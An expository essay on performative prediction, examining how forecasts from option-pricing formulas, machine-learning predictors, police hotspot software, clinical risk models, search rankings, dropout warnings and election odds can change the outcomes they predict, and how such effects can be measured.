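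For Healy, the formula was therefore also a genuine discovery. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a game in which whoever starts can always win by a simple trick that no player has noticed. The trick was always there, but once somebody points it out, nobody can go on playing as before. An accurate forecast may likewise describe something real and change it by doing so.

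### What the case implies for neutrality

Option prices could come to fit the formula without anyone wanting them to. Black sold his sheets to make money, and traders bought them for the same reason. Some economists, including Friedman, campaigned to make the new financial contracts acceptable to regulators, but they were promoting a market rather than the accuracy of an equation. The formula could therefore be neutral in aim without being neutral in effect. Since traders using the formula helped produce the prices in Rubinstein's tests, the good fit from 1976 to 1978 does not show that the formula described a market it had not influenced.

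The case also partly supports the defenders of neutrality. MacKenzie rejects what he calls the "crude claim" that any formula would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it. Suppose an error in the algebra had doubled the formula's prices. In the example above, the option would have sold for $10, and anyone could have sold it, set up the matching half share for $5 and kept the difference. Buyers would have lost money until they stopped using the formula. So the economists influenced prices but could not have chosen whatever prices they liked.

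The critique is harder to reconcile with the premise that people who act on a prediction know what they are acting on. A trader with a sheet of values could use them without understanding the mathematics, and a clerk whose software contains the formula may not know it is there. Their employers may know, so the premise could be true of a firm but false of its staff.

None of this shows that Black, Scholes or Merton did anything wrong. A trader who lost an easy profit because prices came into line with the model has no obvious complaint against them, and buyers may well have got fairer prices. Blaming someone for an effect requires showing at least that it was harmful and that the person could have foreseen or avoided it, and the evidence about option prices doesn't settle either question.

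The sociologists John Law and John Urry made a sharper accusation in *Enacting the Social* (2004), arguing that research methods help to make the social world and that a social science which hides this from itself is pretending "to an innocence that it cannot have". If "innocence" means having no effect, the charge is fair against anyone who claims to be a mere observer while traders or officials act on their work. If it means being free of blame, the charge does not follow, because people have plenty of effects for which nobody would blame them. Law and Urry also allege concealment, so their charge has less force against a forecaster who publishes an estimate of her own influence.

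### Disputes over the concept

The philosopher Uskali Mäki objects that Callon and MacKenzie misused Austin's idea. In the right circumstances, saying "I promise" is itself the promise, not a cause of it. As Lowe explains the objection, economics would be performative in this sense only if presenting a model to a suitable audience were enough to make the world of the model real. Option prices changed because traders calculated values and placed orders, which is ordinary cause and effect. Mäki does not think this threatens realism about economics, since economists are part of society and good social science will study their effects along with other causes.

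Francesco Guala, another philosopher, replies that causing and constituting are less distinct than Mäki supposes, because constituting something also requires certain causes to be in place. For example, "I promise" would do nothing among people who had never learned to expect a promise to be kept. Ortmann replies instead that Austin counted effects on listeners among the things people do with words, so Callon and MacKenzie were free to study those effects. Mäki may be right about the terminology, but his point does not help defend neutrality, because people are usually held responsible for what they cause, whether or not they also constituted it.

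Ortmann nevertheless finds fault with the sociologists' definitions. Callon defined performative discourse as discourse that helps to construct the reality it describes, yet also wrote that all science is performative. Some science doesn't fit that definition, since astronomers who reclassify Pluto change textbooks without changing Pluto itself. Ortmann therefore calls a claim generically performative if it has any effect, and reflexively performative if it affects the thing it is about in a way that bears on the claim's accuracy.

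To apply the second label, one has to decide what a model is about, which is not always obvious. Black and Scholes sometimes treated their formula as a description of market prices and sometimes as advice to traders about what price would be rational under certain assumptions. As advice, the formula is just as correct whether or not anyone follows it, and Chicago prices have no bearing on it. The developer of a credit score could try the same defence, but with less success, because the score is a forecast about a particular borrower, and the lender's response to it affects that borrower.

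The term "performativity" has spread far beyond economics. In *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines*, Caliskan describes a review, written with MacKenzie and two other colleagues, of 3,532 works with the word in their titles. The reviewers found that it had come to mean many things, and that some writers treated everything as performative. They suggest asking whether a description changes devices, actors, other descriptions, or the networks that connect them. A credit score might change a device, if a bank builds it into its pricing software, or an actor, if a borrower learns to behave in ways that raise the score. A developer who is told only that the score is performative does not learn what it has changed, or for whom.

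### The charge against machine learning

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) criticize machine-learning researchers for treating performativity as a technical problem to solve. Their thirteen theses draw on fifteen years of applied work in government and public policy. They regard influence as normal for any model that informs decisions about people, and they want institutions to keep monitoring and revising such models instead of looking for an equilibrium.

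One of their examples is a prosecutor's office that uses a score to decide which cases to pursue first. Staff interview witnesses and analyse evidence in the high-scoring cases, which may make those cases stronger. Refitting the model to the results could then confirm the high scores. The charge is fair to the extent that the office could use the test for performative stability to check whether refitting still changes the model, but not whether staff had worked on the right cases.

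The critique is less fair as a description of what the technical work can do. The distinction between learning and steering is technical, but it lets a critic ask whether a lender's model improved by forecasting borrowers better or by changing them. De Unánue and Sobrino also rely on performative stability. To evaluate a model whose use changes the data, they propose combining stable points with continuous monitoring by people with the power to revise the model's objectives. They seem to object more to treating stability as sufficient than to the concept itself.

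They also claim that every deployed machine-learning system is at least effectively performative, which is more than their examples can show. A score that staff ignore is performative only in the generic sense, so the effect has to be measured in each case.

Their alternative is to judge a model by whether its use produces the effects the institution wants, compared with what the institution did before. They leave the choice of those effects to the people with a stake in the system, not to the engineers. This addresses the prosecutor's problem directly but gives up neutrality in aim. If an office keeps whichever model best produces the results it wants, the model's scores may no longer be the most accurate available, and a defence lawyer reading them would need to know what the office was trying to achieve.

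## Why accurate predictions do not show a lack of influence

A predictor's accuracy does not show that it only describes the world, though people who sell or use predictors often defend them this way. A track record compares each forecast with the outcome that followed it, and contains no information about what would have followed a different forecast or no forecast. In Rubinstein's tests of option prices, for example, traders were using the formula when they set the prices that seemed to confirm it.

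A predictor can heavily influence outcomes and still predict them accurately. A defender might expect influence to show up as errors in the record, because people's reactions to forecasts should make the outcomes diverge from them, much as Morgenstern thought.

### Calibration whatever people do

Perdomo considers predictors that influence outcomes but not the features they use. A health forecast, for instance, may change a patient's treatment and so the risk of heart disease, but it can't change the patient's age or past smoking. Outcomes may otherwise depend on forecasts in any way, and may even jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

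Perdomo holds these predictors to a stricter standard than calibration, called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average within each group on a list as well as overall. For example, among smokers over sixty who receive a forecast of 30%, about 30% should develop the disease. Adding groups to the list makes the standard stricter. In the 1954 proofs, the average forecast only had to equal the average outcome.

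The method for meeting this standard comes from a guessing game in which a forecaster announces a forecast each round and an opponent who has seen it picks the outcome. Some strategies keep the forecaster multicalibrated in the long run against any opponent. One such algorithm adds up its past errors before each round, giving more weight to those it made about similar people and at similar forecasts. If outcomes have tended to exceed the forecasts even at the top of the scale, it forecasts 1, which no outcome can exceed. If they have tended to fall short even at the bottom, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it forecasts a point on the scale where past errors cancel out. Errors in one direction therefore cannot keep accumulating, whatever the opponent does.

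A public that reacts to forecasts acts as the opponent, usually a less hostile one, so the guarantee still holds. After many rounds, the deployer keeps every version of the predictor and picks one at random for each new person. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, as in ordinary statistics, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. The algorithm never needs an estimate of how people respond.

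Perdomo also proves that such a predictor is performatively stable for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error. On the data it produces, for example, 30% of the people who receive a forecast of 30% experience the outcome, so no alternative covered by the checks can have a lower squared error on that data.

Suppose an auditor receives two sets of records. The first shows what happened to each person after the forecast. In the second, each real outcome is replaced by the result of tossing a coin weighted to match the forecast. If the predictor is multicalibrated for the auditor's tests, the auditor can't use any of them to tell the two sets apart. Perdomo remarks that someone who saw only the data might think the predictor had no influence and was "just a great predictor".

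The auditor's finding is therefore no evidence for or against influence, because the algorithm would have the same clean record whether its forecasts changed nothing or determined almost everything.

### A calibrated forecast that is almost the worst available

Perdomo's example is a world of the second kind. It has no features, so the predictor has no basis for treating one person differently from another. The outcome occurs one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less often if the forecast is above 50%.

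| Forecast | Actual rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.010 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.250 |
| 51% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.193 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.010 |

No single forecast is exactly right, but the deployer can be right on average by tossing a coin between two forecasts, say 50% and 50.1%. The outcome then occurs 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49.1% of the time after the higher one, so the average forecast and the average rate are both 50.05%. An auditor who separated the two forecasts would find each about one percentage point off. Any check that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike would find almost no error, and the deployer can make the error it finds as small as desired by moving the two forecasts closer together.

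This predictor would pass a demanding audit, yet it explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its performative risk is 0.25, the same as for someone who predicts 50% before every toss of a fair coin. The highest possible risk in this world is 0.2501. Forecasting 0% for everyone, or 100% for everyone, would lower the risk to 0.01, because nearly everyone would then do as forecast.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. The example also shows that the risk score is a poor measure of whether the steering is good. If the outcome were loan default, a lender that told all its customers they would default would score exactly as well as one that told them all they would repay.

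*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) had already shown that ordinary retraining can have a similar result. In a simple version of its example, the predictor is a single number θ, the outcome z is always 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For any fixed z, this loss is lowest when θ equals z, so it seems to reward accuracy. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so a predictor that starts at 10 moves to 8, then 6.4, and eventually towards 0, the only stable point. But because z is 0.8θ, the performative risk is −0.3θ². It starts at −30 and rises with every round towards 0, its highest possible value, so each round makes the predictor worse. If θ had started at 100, the risk would have risen by 3,000.

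However, the example depends on an unusual loss, which is half the squared error without the term z²/2. Dropping that term is harmless when the data are fixed, because it is the same for every predictor. Here the predictor influences z, so dropping the term rewards large outcomes. If the term were included, the stable point would be the best one. Perdomo's example uses ordinary squared error, so it is better evidence about forecasting.

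### What stability guarantees

Perdomo's result covers only predictors that do not affect features. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) dropped that restriction and made no assumption about how people respond. Their result applies to "no-regret" algorithms, which update a model as data arrive. An algorithm's regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Gradient descent, the standard way of training models by many small corrections, is no-regret for a wide class of losses.

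The deployer achieves stability with a mixture, picking at random among all the models the algorithm has produced. A single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, finding it can be computationally intractable. The result extends to several firms whose models affect the same public.

In a town where everyone goes to the beach if it is forecast to be less than half full, and otherwise stays away, no forecast comes true. A forecaster who retrains only on the latest day will keep alternating between forecasting a full beach and an empty one. If she instead forecasts the average of all the days so far, and the beach was full on the first day, her next forecasts will be 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, and they will settle close to 50%. Over a long record, no fixed forecast would have matched the recorded attendance noticeably better. Yet the beach is either full or empty every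 day, so her forecast is wrong by about 50 percentage points each time.

No other forecast for this town could have done better, even allowing for people's reactions, so the mixture is close to optimal as well as stable. In Perdomo's example, by contrast, the stable predictor is nearly the worst. Farina and Perdomo leave open what conditions would make stable predictors optimal.

Stability is useful because it leaves the deployer no reason to retrain, which rules out a runaway loop in which each new model changes the data and so makes another necessary. But stability does not limit how much the predictor has already changed outcomes.

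### Three police captains

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling forecasts can produce "errors without error signals". When a forecast fails, the failure is a signal that may lead somebody to look for the cause. A self-fulfilling forecast gives no such signal because it comes true, even if there were never good grounds for it.

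They imagine police captains in one city who receive daily forecasts of which areas will be crime hotspots. A faulty software update has made the forecasts essentially random, but nobody knows this. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the hotspots. Captain Rotation keeps patrols at their usual strength and uses the forecasts to share out the hardest shifts fairly. Captain Avoidance sends her officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress.

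Suppose every area has 100 offences in a month. Each captain sees the number that police record, which is 40 with normal patrols, 60 with extra patrols and 20 with reduced patrols.

| Captain | Patrols in forecast hotspots | Offences recorded in hotspots | Offences recorded in other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Extra | 60 | 40 |
| Rotation | Normal | 40 | 40 |
| Avoidance | Reduced | 20 | 40 |

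Captain Rotation sees the same amount of crime in the hotspots as elsewhere, and Captain Avoidance sees less, so both have a reason to call the data scientists. Captain Deployment sees 50% more crime in the hotspots and is likely to trust the software more next month. If the data scientists then retrain the software on her records, its random choices will become a pattern in the data.

All three captains had equally bad forecasts, and crime itself was the same everywhere. They differed only in how they used the forecasts, so a predictor's good record can reflect what users did with it as much as its quality.

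King and Mertens accept that Captain Deployment perhaps should have known better, since more officers will usually record more crime. She could also have looked for a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, which would have removed the false confirmation. But they point out that organisations often turn to prediction because they don't understand a situation well, and the link between forecast and outcome may then be hard to see. Staff may have no better check than comparing forecasts with results. They can do this conscientiously and still miss the error, while everyone, including the staff themselves, thinks they were careful.

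In some cases, comparing predictions with outcomes can never reveal an error. King and Mertens describe doctors who use a test to predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and therefore withdraw life support. The patient dies, as predicted. If doctors act on every such prognosis, no patient survives to show that the test was wrong, so even a long run of correct predictions is no evidence of how good the test is.

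### A cancer model that stays accurate and does harm

The coma case is extreme because the decision determines the outcome. Harm can also go unnoticed when treatment only changes the odds, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows with a hypothetical hospital.

The hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to relieve symptoms rather than cure the disease. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to keep it for those likely to live longest, and has researchers build a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they get lower forecasts and lose the treatment. But radiotherapy helped these patients, because fast-growing tumours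 respond better to it, and the hospital now gives it only to patients it does not help.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive six months. The treatment makes no difference to the first group, but without it only 30 of the second group survive. Once the hospital follows the model, 20 more patients die within six months.

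Medical researchers often judge such a model by its discrimination, or how well it ranks patients, usually measured by the AUC. For this model, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that with only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one.

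Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing ones, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards, both figures are 70 of 100, and the AUC is 0.70. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved. The model ranks patients better because 20 more patients with fast-growing tumours died.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting. A hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now treats only patients whose forecast is above some threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the forecast is of something good, such as survival, and the treatment harms neither the patients above the threshold nor those below it, the AUC can never fall after deployment, whether the model was good or bad to begin with. Patients are harmed if they lose a treatment that would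 have helped them or gain one that hurts them.

The same change in AUC can therefore mean opposite things. If the hospital had treated no one and then began treating the patients with the best prospects, a rise in AUC would mean that those patients were living longer. A fall can also result from successful treatment. Suppose a model gives one group a 20% risk of a heart attack and another group of the same size a 10% risk, and doctors prescribe a drug that halves the risk in the first group. Both groups now have a 10% risk, and the AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.50. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might think the model was worthless and withdraw it, even though the AUC fell because the model had helped doctors prevent heart attacks.

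A calibration check would at first have revealed a problem with the cancer model, because it forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if its use changed no outcomes, either because doctors treated each group as before or because the changes in treatment made no difference.

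One form of accuracy therefore does support the defence. If a developer fits a model to data from before its use and doesn't update it, and the model remains calibrated once people act on it, that is some evidence that it had little effect on outcomes. The proof depends on the simple setting, though. With more varied patients, a change in treatment could help some and harm others with the same forecast, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving the model calibrated.

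Retraining removes even this evidence. When the forecasts for fast-growing tumours turn out too high, the hospital's engineers will probably refit the model, which will then forecast 30%. That is still below the threshold, so those patients go without radiotherapy and 30% of them survive. The refitted model is performatively stable and calibrated on the data it produces. The 20 extra deaths continue, but comparing forecasts with outcomes, the only check that had revealed them, no longer does so.

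None of this shows how often such harm occurs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, but in their simulations some harmful models kept or improved their discrimination even where treatment effects were moderate, with the AUC sometimes rising by more than 0.1. Doctors do follow the practice that worries the researchers, using prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. American and European regulators call for monitoring after deployment, but they seem to mean mostly monitoring of predictive performance.

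### What a control group can show

A defender of neutrality can accept all these examples and reply that they discredit only the usual way of checking predictors, because an experiment can detect influence that a track record does not reveal. In Perdomo's example, an experimenter could give a forecast of 10% to a randomly chosen half of the population and 90% to the other half. The outcome would then occur in 11% of the first half and 89% of the second, so a few dozen people would be enough to reveal the influence.

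*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that assigns predictions to cases at random and compares the outcomes. Developers can run it while collecting data, before training a model. However, the test can require a prohibitive number of cases. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 30% needs about 90 patients in each group. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 49%, it needs about 39,000 in each group.

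Using random predictions also means deceiving the people who act on them. In a school experiment published in 1968, which King and Mertens describe, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact, they had chosen about a fifth of the children at random. Eight months later, they reported, those children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the others'. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to let researchers give cancer doctors random prognoses.

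Withholding real predictions is easier to justify. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign doctors or other caregivers to work with or without the model, then compare their patients' outcomes. In the cancer example, 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive under doctors without the model, compared with 30% under doctors with it. Comparing the hospital before and after it adopted the model would provide weaker evidence, because other treatments and policies may have changed too.

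Researchers have shown that such trials are feasible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which an AI adviser was switched on for some clinicians and off for others, and patients did not know which kind of clinician they had. The adviser was a language model, not an outcome predictor, but a hospital could switch a predictor on and off in the same way. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* describes a more elaborate design for a predictive tool that supports online therapy. The researchers gave therapists in the control group a cover story implying that they were in the experimental group, so that different expectations would not be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

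A hospital can also run a model in silent mode, where it makes forecasts for real patients but doctors don't see them. The forecasts cannot affect treatment, so their accuracy reflects only how well the model describes patients under existing care. That accuracy does not show that the forecasts will have no influence on outcomes once doctors see them. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of tools that warn of a dangerous reaction to infection, lists silent mode and randomised trials among the ways to test a model's real effect, but calls such evidence "still scarce".

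The defence's reply therefore works best for predictors whose output a deployer can show to some people and not to others. It is much weaker for public forecasts. A published warning about a bank cannot be withheld from half its depositors, and if the bank fails, there is no identical bank without a warning to compare it with.

Where a trial is possible, a company that relies on neutrality in effect may not welcome either result. If outcomes differ between the groups, the predictor is not neutral in effect, and if they don't, customers may ask why they are paying for it. Some customers will have a good reason to pay, because a forecast can be useful without changing what it predicts. Captain Rotation wanted to know where the hard shifts would be so that she could share them out, and accurate forecasts would have helped her do that without changing the recorded crime in any area.

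## How much deployed predictors change outcomes

A predictor's effect on outcomes differs from case to case, and somebody has to measure it. Neither the predictor's accuracy nor its developer's good intentions show how large the effect is. Swapping the top two results on a search page can reduce clicks on the original top result by nearly half. A predictor used in schools accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out, but it may have changed graduation rates only slightly or not at all.

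### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can move people through its predictions. An investigator first chooses a group of people, something to record about each of them, and a set of actions that the firm could take, such as deploying a different predictor. Then:

performative power = the average change in people's data that an action would cause, for whichever action would cause the most

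The change for each person is the distance between their current data and their data if the firm took a given action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the example of a company that publishes traffic predictions. Suppose 1,000 commuters use its app, and the investigator records whether each takes the bridge or the tunnel. One change to the predictions would make 50 of them switch, and another would make 300 switch. If the company has no other options, its performative power is 0.3. The direction of the switching doesn't matter, so the power would still be 0.3 if 150 drivers moved to the bridge and 150 to the tunnel, leaving the number of cars on each road unchanged.

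The investigator does not need to know what the company wants, because the formula includes only what the company could do and how that would affect people. A company that cares only about accuracy has the same power as one that wants to steer drivers, if both have the same options and drivers would respond in the same way. Hardt and colleagues designed the measure for competition law, partly because regulators find it hard to define the markets in which digital platforms compete.

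A regulator also doesn't have to test every action, because power is the largest effect available, so it is at least as large as the effect of any one action. The true figure may also be higher because experiments usually compare averages. If equal numbers of drivers switched each way, a researcher who only counted the cars on each road would miss all 300 of them.

A firm may have power without using it, so high power does not show that its current predictor changes anything. But if switching the predictor off is one of the actions considered, zero power means the predictor is neutral in effect for the people and outcome the investigator chose. Low power also limits what a firm can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that such a firm can do hardly any better than train its model on the data it already has. In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most power, while two firms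 offering perfect substitutes can have none.

### Why ordinary records hide the effect

Most predictors are deterministic, so people with the same features always get the same score. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this makes the effect of the scores impossible to identify in general, even if the deployer has recorded every score and outcome.

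In the lending example with two groups of borrowers, the groups' repayment rates differed by 28.6 points under the stable predictor, and the forecasts had added 8.6 of those points. The lender's records would look exactly the same if the forecasts had no effect and the groups differed by 28.6 points anyway. Data on more borrowers would not distinguish the two cases, because nobody in the first group ever receives the second group's score.

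Records from two different predictors could show how much forecasts change outcomes. When the lender gave everyone a 50% forecast, 60% of the first group repaid. After one retraining, the forecast for that group rose to 60%, and 63% repaid. If nothing else changed, the 10-point rise in the forecast raised repayment by 3 points. The lender can work this out only if it kept the old forecasts, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues urge deployers to record predictions alongside outcomes.

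Records from a single predictor can also be enough to estimate its effect on outcomes under certain conditions. A developer may have added random noise to the scores, perhaps to protect privacy, so that similar people receive different ones. Or the model may be more complicated than the process it predicts. If repayment would otherwise rise smoothly with income, but the scores zigzag, any matching zigzag in repayment must come from the scores. If a developer sorts people into a few categories, people just on either side of a boundary are nearly alike but receive different labels. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume throughout that scores do not change people's features and that one person's score does not affect another person's outcome. The second assumption could fail in a school with a fixed number of tutoring places.

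A deployer who ignores a predictor's effect on outcomes will also forecast badly after changing models. Suppose each extra point in the score raises the outcome by 0.3 points, and a new model's scores are 20 points higher than the old model's. Forecasts fitted to the old records will then be 6 points too low.

### Search results

A search engine ranks pages using predictions about which ones people will want. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for pushing rival price-comparison services down the results and showing its own in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. One question in the case was how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging the page. *An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment on this question.

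The researchers wrote a browser extension that could alter the search results page before the user saw it. For each search, it randomly chose to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the advertisements or shopping boxes, or combine a swap with hiding. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used it for their everyday searches. The researchers analysed 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

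Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when a browser extension swapped it with the second result. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Where Google showed a shopping box, a lower position combined with boxes and advertisements on the page cut the top result's clicks by 66%. The researchers estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of the visitors to a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. This estimate assumes a somewhat smaller effect when the site ranks second.

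Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. The researchers conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable, at least if the engine shows everyone the same order. Google's top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there, so Google's order was not arbitrary. Still, engineers who judged rankings only by clicks could have found support for several different ones.

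Users may click the first result because they trust the engine to put the best one there or because they don't look any further, and the experiment measures both effects together. If engineers treat clicks as evidence of relevance, a result's position also affects its recorded relevance.

The experiment can't show whether people found what they wanted, or how they would adapt if Google changed its ranking permanently. The researchers recruited the volunteers through personal contact and email, so the exact figures may not apply to other users, although the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a shift of two places. Only about 600 searches were on Bing, too few for a reliable comparison. A ranking with no effect is also hard to define, because some result has to come first, and even an alphabetical order would send more clicks to the pages at the top.

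### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a forecast of each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and race, and labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The department recommended that schools start with the high-risk pupils, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe what schools should do for them or systematically record what help they received.

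*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils with what happened to them.

| Label | Forecast chance of graduating on time | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Above about 81.5% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | About 75.5% to 81.5% | 83% |
| High risk | Below about 75.5% | Under 70% |

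The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80, but its forecasts were too pessimistic. White pupils with a forecast graduation chance of about 35% graduated 80% of the time. Non-White pupils who graduated at that rate had forecasts of about 60%. A school that started with the lowest forecasts would therefore have helped White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk.

A successful warning system would also make its own forecasts look too pessimistic, because help would keep some of the predicted dropouts in school. To find out whether this had happened, the researchers compared pupils just either side of the boundaries between labels. A pupil with a predicted 75.4% chance of graduating is much like one with a 75.6% chance, but only the first is labelled high risk and gets priority. A jump in the graduation rate at the boundary would therefore be evidence that the label had an effect.

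For the 1,888 pupils nearest the boundary between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). For the 2,746 pupils nearest the boundary between low and moderate risk, the estimated rise was 2.2 points, and the interval again included zero. The results were still inconclusive when the analysis was limited to schools that actively used the system. An effect of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the gap in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But it would be far too small to explain why the forecasts were so pessimistic, at least for pupils near the boundary.

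The label is meant to influence outcomes through a school's decision, when a counsellor sees it and arranges tutoring or other help. It might also affect what teachers believe about pupils, or what pupils believe about themselves. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former pupil, objected that "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". If help raised graduation and stigma lowered it, the researchers would have measured only the combined effect. Schools also decide who graduates, so a label could conceivably make staff more or less lenient with a borderline pupil.

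Everyone in the comparison had a forecast and a label, so the design cannot show how pupils would have done without the system. It also cannot show how the label affected pupils far from the boundary, including those at the greatest risk.

The randomised trials of similar systems were short. In a federal trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, roughly half the schools introduced an early warning system. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues report that chronic absence fell slightly after a year and that the other outcomes did not change, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failure also fell in the same trial. Neither result shows whether more pupils graduated.

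The effect in Wisconsin may have been weak because finding the pupils at risk was never the main difficulty. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well using only information about schools and districts. Perdomo told The Markup that this would be a "much more actionable" way to raise graduation rates.

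### Election odds and turnout

Forecasters often publish a candidate's chance of winning instead of an expected share of the vote. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether this makes races look more decided than they are, and whether people are then less likely to vote.

In a survey, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race. Under the researchers' assumptions, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning. People shown the vote share expected her to get 56.5%, while people shown only the chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Around 93% said they would vote, whichever forecast they had seen.

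Because people risk nothing by saying so, the researchers also had 1,171 people play a game for money. In each of five rounds, players joined a team and saw its expected vote share and its chance of winning, both set at random. They could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it didn't. When the odds were 70 to 30, voting was 3.4 percentage points lower than at even odds (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 90 to 10, it was 6.9 points lower. The expected vote share had no detectable effect.

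The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute that followed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the survey had been underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman could not see where Silver got this, but the survey gives it some support, because people who saw the 87% figure put the candidate's chance at only 70%. However, people who saw the equivalent vote share put the chance at about 60%, so the odds still made the race look more settled than the vote share did.

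Oleg Urminsky raised a more serious doubt. Four of the studies he ran with Lucy Shen, with 854 people in total, found no statistically significant effect of forecasts on whether people intended to vote. A reply on behalf of Westwood and colleagues was that intentions are the wrong thing to measure when almost everyone says they will vote. Urminsky also pointed out that odds mislead people most in lopsided races, where a great many supporters would have to stay at home to change the winner, and least in close races, where a few missing votes could be enough. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to be informative, and concluded that he did not know whether such forecasts could swing an election.

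Forecasts here influence voters by changing their beliefs about whether their vote matters. Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that their game does not measure voting in a real election, where people also have loyalties, feel a sense of duty and are visited by campaigners. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Swaying the Public*, came closer to real conditions by putting forecasts of governor races in 33 states on a website during the 2022 midterms, but they studied emotions, trust and intentions.

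Other evidence comes from real elections, though not from ordinary forecasts. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls come close to giving the result, so a forecast published weeks earlier would probably have less effect. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Traders may have been reacting to the mistaken forecast, but they could have misread the partial counts themselves.

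### Credit and medicine

Loans and hospital care are standard examples of performative prediction, but researchers often use them to explain how predictions influence outcomes without measuring the size of the effect. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, repeats the example of a bank whose interest rates make default more likely. It also describes a hospital that prevents some readmissions by following up with patients who are predicted to return soon after discharge. Both accounts are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how many defaults a score causes or how many readmissions it prevents.

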